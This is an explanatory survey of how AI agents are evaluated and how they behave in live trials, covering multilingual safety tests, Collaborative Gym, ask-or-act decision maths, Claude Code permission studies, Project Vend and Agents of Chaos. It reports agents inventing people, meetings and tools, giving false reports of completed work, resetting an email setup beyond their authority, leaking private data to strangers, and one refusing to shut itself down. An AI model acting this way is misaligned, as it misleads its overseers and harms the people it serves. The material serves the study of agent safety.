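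Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third kind was innocent but easy to handle unsafely. For example, two contacts had the same name, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Two models acted as agents. Human annotators and two judge models labelled each trajectory pass or fail.

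The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks and the smaller one between 14% and 35%, depending on the language. Some failures were not dangerous, since an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One of them created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly.

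The larger judge model disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The annotators passed only about 35% of the trajectories overall, so a judge that failed every one would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. In their worst languages, the judge models did no better than that.

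EverydayBench's judge model was given written criteria for each task, and it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge models in the institutes' exercise had to work out whether a request was malicious and whether the agent had gone too far. One labelled a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as a harmless request. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task, then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had started, while some judge models passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge model wrote that the agent had started the task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

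The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. Leniency is the worse error in a safety test because it lets unsafe behaviour pass.

The human labels were imperfect. Each model ran only once in each language, translation errors broke some of the tools, and annotators sometimes disagreed about the same trajectory. They were unsure, for instance, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing begins and giving judge models clear definitions of both passing and failing. Their first prompt for the judges listed only the ways to fail, and the judges marked some successful runs as failures.

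## Agents that share a task with a person and choose when to ask (Collaborative Gym)

In τ²-Bench the customer can act as well as talk, but the customer and agent still take turns, unlike two people working on the same document. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test platform, developed at Stanford University, in which a person and an agent can both change the same piece of work and message each other at any time. The agent therefore has to decide repeatedly whether to continue working, ask the person something, or wait.

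### A shared workspace

The platform began with three tasks. In travel planning, the agent and the person search for flights, hotels and restaurants, and both can edit the plan. In the second task, they write the related work section of a research paper. In the third, they analyse tables of data in a shared notebook that runs code. Some information stays private, such as each side's search results during travel planning.

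Besides taking task-specific actions, the agent can send a message or wait while its partner continues. The platform notifies the agent when the shared work changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The most successful agents use what Shao and colleagues call situational planning, in which the language model first chooses whether to act, send a message or do nothing, and then works out the details.

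In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the person and has information the agent can't see, such as a travel budget limit. In the real condition, people use a web page with a chat panel, and the agent searches with real services such as Google Maps.

Collaborative Gym measures the outcome in two ways. The *delivery rate* is the share of attempts that produce a result within 30 steps, and *task performance* scores the delivered results from 0 to 1. It also evaluates the process by measuring the person's satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how evenly the person and the agent share the initiative.

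### Initiative as an entropy

A message takes initiative if it directs the work or tries to establish something both sides need to know, for instance by asking whether the user would consider another date. Merely answering a question doesn't count. A language model labels each message, and the platform calculates the *initiative entropy*

H = −Σ p_i log_N(p_i),

where N is the number of parties and p_i is party i's share of the messages that take initiative. If any party has a share of zero, H is set to 0. With one person and one agent, the logarithm has base 2.

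- An even split gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the highest possible value.
- A 9-to-1 split gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47.

A split of 9 to 1 gets the same score whether the agent or the user leads, and a low score doesn't always mean bad teamwork. In one of the paper's examples, an agent analysing birth rates during the pandemic asked the user which years and birth outcomes mattered and what to do with faulty rows. Most of the questions were sensible, but H was 0 because the user only answered. The model's labels are also rough, with an average Cohen's kappa of only 0.425 against two human annotators on a sample of 60 messages.

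### Working together and working alone

Shao and colleagues compared these agents with fully autonomous ones, which received the same initial request but could not contact anyone. With simulated partners, the collaborative agents usually delivered fewer results, but those results were often better. The last column of this table, for travel planning, multiplies the two measures, which effectively scores a missing plan as 0.

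| Model | Delivery rate, alone / together | Score of delivered plans, alone / together | Score with missing plans as 0, alone / together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98% / 85% | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% / 94% | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% / 71% | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.48 / 0.50 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a clear advantage in the last column. For the other three models, the better plans roughly made up for the missing ones.

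In the real condition, 99 people completed 150 sessions with the GPT-4o agent, 50 for each task, and every session delivered a result. Participants then compared the joint result with one that the autonomous agent had produced from their initial request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The last figure is uncertain because the sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 79%.

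People preferred work they had helped to shape, but these win rates don't measure how much the agent's teamwork contributed. Users supplied extra information and did some of the work directly (21–32% of their actions were changes or searches in the workspace, rather than messages or waiting). The study also didn't include a comparison with people working alone. Satisfaction was highest for data analysis, at 4.06, and lowest for related work, at 3.06, where users often knew the field well and had to give instructions step by step.

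In another test, professional travel planners and data analysts used the same agent with and without enforced turns, and 70% preferred the version without them. They all used the turn-taking version first, though, so practice may explain some of that preference.

### What went wrong

Three of the researchers read all 150 real sessions and 150 simulated ones and labelled the failures. A session could contain several kinds.

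| Kind of failure | Real sessions | Simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, such as not reporting progress | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness, such as forgetting earlier messages | 40% | 47% |
| Planning, such as repeating an action | 39% | 43% |
| Awareness of the tools and their limits | 28% | 13% |
| Adapting to the individual user | 16% | 11% |

In one session the agent kept hitting the same error in its code. It didn't ask for help at the right time or use the suggestions it received. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The categories are still useful, because a more capable model can finish the work without keeping its partner informed.

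### Act, ask or wait

The assistant can choose between the three options by comparing how much trouble each is likely to cause the user. Suppose a user with two calls on Friday tells the assistant to "move the Friday call", and the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to the client call and 0.3 to the other one. Moving the wrong call causes 10 units of trouble, and asking a question causes 1. The expected trouble from guessing is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which is more than the trouble from asking, so the assistant should ask.

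More generally, if the likelier reading has probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, asking is better when

c < (1 − p)L.

With these values, the assistant should guess only if it is more than 90% sure. The comparison assumes the user answers promptly and correctly, and the result can change if they don't.

| Situation | Expected cost of guessing | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
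| The user answers at once | 3 | 1 |
| The move is easy to undo, so a mistake costs 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The user has a 50% chance of answering in time | 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
| The user has a 20% chance of answering in time | 3 | 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 |
| The user answers after five hours, and each hour of delay costs 0.5 | 3 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| The user is tired of questions, so another costs 4 | 3 | 4 |
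| The user answers carelessly and is wrong 25% of the time | 3 | 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 |

In the third and fourth rows, the assistant guesses if no answer comes. Waiting makes sense when the information may arrive without the assistant asking. If there is a 60% chance that an email by noon will settle which call the user meant, and the delay costs 0.5, then waiting and asking only if necessary has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9, slightly less than the cost of 1 for asking at once.

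An agent can also state an assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, counts this separately from asking and from showing no awareness that a request is unclear. This approach suits reversible actions because the user has to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same comparison to language models with many possible readings and questions. Let b be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. If answer y would change the beliefs to b_y, the value of question q is

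VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the question's cost. For the Friday call, V(b) is −3 and every answer would raise it to 0, so the question is worth 3. Subtracting its cost of 1 leaves a net gain of 2.

The language model estimates all the probabilities itself. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one series of games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. The rule can evidently overestimate how much a question will help, and Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing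 animals. They also apply the same penalty to every question, which doesn't account for users getting tired of answering.

### An assistant that waited too long

Long before language models, researchers built agents whose users were sometimes slow to respond. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, a system their research group used to organise its own work in the early 2000s. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

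The first version of Friday learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while Friday waited for its user to say whether they were coming. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One user's Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user hadn't replied in time. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

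The team's solution was to plan a sequence of steps in advance. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting once to buy time, keep waiting, and decide alone only if there was still no answer. For the simplest such plan, asking and then taking over at time T, the expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)].

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and W(t) is the harm from having kept everyone waiting until t. Asking a capable but slow user is worthwhile if W rises slowly, and postponing the meeting lowers W but carries a fixed penalty. Delay mostly harms the other people at the meeting, whom a comparison of only one user and one agent would leave out.

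### When the agent doesn't know the goal

In an *assistance game*, the agent doesn't know what the person wants. In the best-known version, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, θ, which only the person knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does and says.

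In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the robot's actions, and it is worthwhile when the answer should improve later choices enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The value-of-information rule covers the same trade-off, but here the person is also a player and can choose actions that make their preferences clear. A robot that is certain of a wrong θ has no reason to ask or to take a correction seriously.

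The standard version assumes that θ stays fixed and comes from a list known in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither assumption is realistic in conversation. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may add that the cake should be vanilla and serve 12, mention after a question that it must contain no dairy, and later name a brand. The paper's *open-universe assistance games* replace the single θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and the reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

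Nobody can calculate the best strategy for such a game exactly, so the researchers' method, GOOD, uses a language model to approximate it in three steps.

1. It proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation, including goals the person has only implied.
2. It removes goals that the agent has achieved or that no longer seem likely.
3. It ranks the remaining sets and passes the likeliest to the part of the agent that chooses actions.

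One version ranks the sets by asking the model which of two is more likely, given the conversation. The winner gets two win points, the loser gets two loss points, and a tie gives each side one point of the same kind. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one has 6 win points and 2 loss points, so its estimated win rate is 6/8, or 0.75. The agent acts on sets with a high enough rate and low enough uncertainty. It also sees the doubtful sets so it can ask about them.

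Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and graded most of the results. In a small comparison, human graders mostly ranked the methods in the same order as the judge model.

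A separate experiment with 30 multiple-choice questions shows that the difficulty lies in coming up with the right candidates. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise ranking picked it every time, while a model simply asked to choose picked it about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the accuracy of pairwise ranking fell to about 33%, no better than the other methods, because ranking can't identify a goal that isn't among the candidates. For example, an assistant that never considers a dairy allergy won't ask about one, however well it ranks the cakes it has thought of.

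### Whether agents ask

Agents built on recent models still often guess when a task is unclear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AM-Bench* from 48 computer tasks, making the goal, background information or constraints of each one ambiguous or leaving them out. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. In three harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5–10.7% of runs on the unclear tasks on average, and in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. Whether an agent asks therefore depends on its harness as well as its model.

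The effect of incomplete instructions depended on what was missing. With the full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and obeyed the constraints in nearly all of those. When the goal was missing, they completed only 13.8%. Removing the constraints left completion at 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one of the omitted rules. The agents had no reason to suspect these rules existed, but the violations matter to users because finished work gives no sign that anything is wrong. Even when the instructions mentioned the constraints ambiguously, only 33.7% of runs both finished the task and obeyed them.

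Asking late can be almost as bad as not asking. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at set points during a task. On one set of tasks, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was 0.40 if the agent never learned the goal. It was 0.78 if the agent learned the goal 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30%, and 0.39 at 70%. Information about which data to use kept its smaller benefit until about halfway. If C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, their model limits the value of an answer at time t to

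VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

A question worth 3 at the start is worth at most 1.5 once half the work depends on a guess.

When agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 did so in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late for most questions about the goal to help. More questions aren't always better, since *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the trials in which it asked any.

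Telling a model to ask when necessary does not reliably fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that the prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Its training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards the model for asking only when the request is ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

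Products may do better than these tests suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

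### Permission requests

A permission request is a yes-or-no question, and the same trade-off applies. Claude Code originally asked before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced users often turned the requests off. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many were still watching what it did.

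By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

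Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The value of a request is the chance that the command is dangerous, times the chance that the person notices, times the harm avoided. The fall in refusals removes more than two-thirds of that value, while each request still takes at least as much of the user's time.

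Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a model check each action and block risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, has a similar automatic reviewer and reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use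 it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Its testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

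## Live trials with many people (Project Vend and Agents of Chaos)

A permission request only helps if it reaches the person who can give permission. An agent that deals with only one user can ask that user. In an office chat, the user, customers and passers-by may all write to the same agent, and some will try to fool it. Two trials put agents in this position for weeks, and the people running them judged the agents mainly by reading the messages and other records. In Project Vend, a model ran a small shop. In Agents of Chaos, 20 researchers probed six agents for weaknesses.

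### A shop in the lunchroom

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

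Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The staff also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow, and had to look them up when it needed them.

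τ-bench calls the customer the user, but in Project Vend the agent acted for the companies that had set up the shop, so its customers were third parties. Almost all of them worked for Anthropic, which made it harder to distinguish customers from people entitled to give the shop instructions.

### Bad deals

Customers tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it gave discount codes to customers who pressed it. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it then sold at a loss. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish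 soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Corrections to Claudius's behavior didn't last. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money over the month.

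Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. This is plausible because an assistant usually works for the person writing to it, while a shopkeeper also has to protect an owner who isn't in the conversation.

Other models had the same weakness. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 customers. Sales passed $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. During one "Happy Hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, paid the $1,000 with that credit, and still had $48,987 left after $13 of other orders. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the offer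 was affordable, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance, then cancelled the orders.

### Invented people and tools

Claudius also gave customers false information. For a time it asked them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who didn't exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It later claimed that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke,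 citing a meeting with the security team that appears in its notes but never took place.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The episode shows that letting an agent keep its own records is risky, since anyone who relied on Claudius's notes would have believed the meeting took place.

CICERO's critics had to infer from the order of its messages whether a false promise was a lie or a changed plan. Andon Labs could sometimes read the agent's reasoning as well. A customer asked one agent, which ran on the small model gpt-oss-20b, who made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team of four, and the customer asked for their names. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no actual names to give, then settled on four invented ones and sent them, so a lapse of memory cannot explain the false answer. Another agent, running on GPT-5, described a tool for filling Amazon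 shopping carts that it didn't have. It kept up the story when an employee threatened to shut it down, and finally offered to stop using the tool. Andon Labs found that nearly all such cases involved inventing something to please a customer.

Andon Labs' staff could still read almost every customer conversation, but not all the reasoning, tool use and messages between agents. They ran monitors to check short, overlapping stretches of the record for obvious misconduct. To save money, they gave the monitors only part of the information the agent had, which was often too little to establish whether a statement was true. Staff therefore occasionally gave longer stretches to a reasoning model. Each agent also had a place for private notes. Andon Labs told the agents that nobody else could see these notes, but staff and monitors read them.

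### What helped the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 and expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before each purchase. Weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on.

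Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some of the tungsten cubes, helped by a laser engraver that Andon Labs had bought.

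A third agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. Anthropic made it chief executive to set targets and approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits give up the whole price, so much of the generosity continued in another form. Cash also miscalculated how far it was from its own sales target by about $64. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is a reason to be careful about using a model to supervise a copy of itself.

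The new models, tools and instructions arrived over the same few months, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of asking for discounts. No shop kept the old set-up for comparison, so the claim that procedures helped depends on the judgement of people who watched the business closely.

The shop was also still easy to manipulate. Anthropic lent both the old and new set-ups to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In one trick, they got Cash to accept a forged document in which a company board suspended Cash's powers.

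### Shops and cafés in 2026

By June 2026 Andon Labs had moved on to larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the office machine was running so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better. He gave no figures and sells the technology, so this is weak evidence.

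Before a conference, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested a newer agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for attendees. It refused to order firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that claimed the approval of senior staff. This is a better result than Cash's, although it involved only one letter. Vendo coped less well with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time.

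In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to open a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell some job applicants it was an AI when it judged that knowing would put them off. The employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

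In August Luna recommended dismissing one of its workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, a manager had to remind Luna that the policy existed, and people reviewed the recommendation before the dismissal. Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event" in a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The dismissal is better evidence about Luna's memory than about how strict an AI manager would be. A visitor in September found the shop without customers and losing money.

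Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026) quotes this and other mistakes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, and the baristas displayed them on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Petersson says that the simpler the business, the better the agents do.

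### Six agents on a chat server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied general assistants with far more access than Project Vend's shopkeepers. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, a memory and tools. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and its own virtual computer, on which it could run any command. Each could also edit the text files that held its memory and operating instructions.

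Every agent had an *owner*, who had set it up and controlled it. Everyone else was a *non-owner*. The owner corresponds to the user, and non-owners to third parties. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail, to find out which failures were possible. The researchers did not try to measure how often failures occurred.

OpenClaw also wakes an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but this function often failed during the study. Even after a repair, the agents seldom pursued anything without detailed instructions, so people started most of what happened. The agents' failures are therefore mainly evidence about how agents respond to people, and provide little evidence of what they would do if left alone.

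### Obedience, leaks and false reports

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. People with no connection to the owners got them to run commands, move files and search the web. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine. The agent Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger but revealed the owner's private email address.

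Some of the leaks happened because agents judged a request by its wording. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number when a non-owner asked for it directly, but later passed on an email containing the number and bank details. Ash announced in a public channel that it would reply "silently via email only".

Ash also gave the clearest false report. Shapira, who was not its owner, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret, and later to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Asking for confirmation was sensible, but Ash should have asked its owner. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where the owner saw it. The reset had only cut off Ash's access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall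 the software by hand.

When asked to watch a file, Ash also started two background programs that would run for ever, announced that the set-up was complete and treated the job as finished. In another test, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they kept replying for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents.

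### When the agents held firm

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents mostly behaved well. One agent refused to pass on a message with hidden instructions for other agents, and wasn't fooled by text made to look like a change to its settings. Another refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had leaked emails, refused to alter them. It could have reached the stored files directly but would only use the email program it had been given.

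In the fifth case, a non-owner asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents later exchanged summaries of their work. Without being told to discuss security, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira asked their owner for guidance.

In the remaining case, a researcher wrote to Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim. But they then confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over, and an impostor in control of it would also have said that all was well. Their agreement added little, because both relied on that account.

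### Whose word counts

Shapira and colleagues argue that agents lack a *stakeholder model*, meaning a stable representation of whom they serve, whom else they affect and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents in both trials tended to satisfy whoever spoke to them most recently, urgently or forcefully.

| What somebody told the agent | True or false | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A whole department had voted to name the chief executive agent "Big Dawg" (Claudius) | No evidence | Believed it, and later announced that an employee had been elected chief executive |
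| A planned contract to buy onions at a fixed price was illegal (Cash) | True, under a US law of 1958 | Cancelled the contract |
| The writer was the agent's owner (Ash) | False | Rejected it in one conversation and accepted it in another |
| The owner's accounts had been taken over (Doug and Mira) | False | Rejected it |
| Senior staff had approved an order (Vendo) | False | Rejected it |

The onion contract shows why an agent can't ignore everyone except its user. Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign, and only a customer's warning stopped them. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard, and that the $10 an hour it proposed was below California's minimum wage. An agent should take facts from anyone, after checking them if it can, but whether it should accept permission depends on who is giving it.

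A third party can also have a fair claim without having any authority. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and finally agreed to leave the server, although it refused to erase its main memory file. The exchange lasted over an hour, until Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, and it stayed. Removing the name would have been a reasonable response to the complaint, but leaving the server was a decision for the owner, whom Ash had not consulted.

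Even shutting an agent down raises this question. Vendo refused when a Fortune employee asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a person. The refusal would be alarming if the request had come from the people in charge of Vendo, but letting any customer close the shop wouldn't be safe either. Lichtenberg does not report whether anyone at Andon Labs made the same request.

Ordinary engineering can fix part of the problem. Ash identified its owner by display name, so it accepted the impostor. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving each agent its owner's permanent account number instead. They consider another part of the problem fundamental, because a language model receives its instructions and everyone's messages as one stream of text, and a stranger's message can therefore always act as an instruction. They conclude that no fix inside the model will be fully reliable.

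If they are right, the important limits should be outside the model. Project Vend had some of these. Claudius couldn't pay for anything without a person. When one of Andon Labs' agents tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who had pretended to have $1 million, a human reviewer stopped the email. Such checks work even when someone has completely fooled the agent. But they also cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among Claude Code's users, so they suit payments better than everyday messages.

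### What live trials can settle

A benchmark can test only the situations its designers think of. Probably no one would have written a test about onion futures, or about an employee who becomes chief executive through a vote on a name. In Agents of Chaos, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Live trials also last long enough for an agent to forget its own policy and for customers to learn its weaknesses. τ-bench covers none of this, because its simulated customer talks to the agent one-on-one and leaves when the task is over.

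A single failure shows that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their paper.

Success is just as hard to interpret. One agent resisted more than 14 versions of the same trick. If each attempt had an independent chance p of working, the chance that 14 would all fail is (1 − p)^14, which is about 5% when p is 0.19. The true rate could be close to one in five. The attempts were also too similar to count as independent. Doug and Mira ran on the same model but responded differently to the same request, so a single run of either would have been misleading.

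Neither trial had a comparison group, such as a human running a similar shop or human assistants dealing with the same 20 people. A human shopkeeper might also have given colleagues discounts. The participants were also unusual, because most worked in AI, knew they were dealing with an agent and enjoyed tricking it. Andon Labs acknowledges that so many attacks make its trials less realistic. Ordinary customers would probably attack less often, but they might also be slower to notice an agent's false statements.

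The analysts choose which episodes to report and how to describe them. Shapira and colleagues present eleven main cases, but one is a success, in which Doug helped Mira download a research paper. Another took place after the two weeks had ended. They also write that Ash deleted its owner's "entire mail server", which could suggest that the emails were lost, although they were still in the mailbox. Readers can check such descriptions against the full Discord log, which the team published. Andon Labs published only excerpts, with some messages left out.

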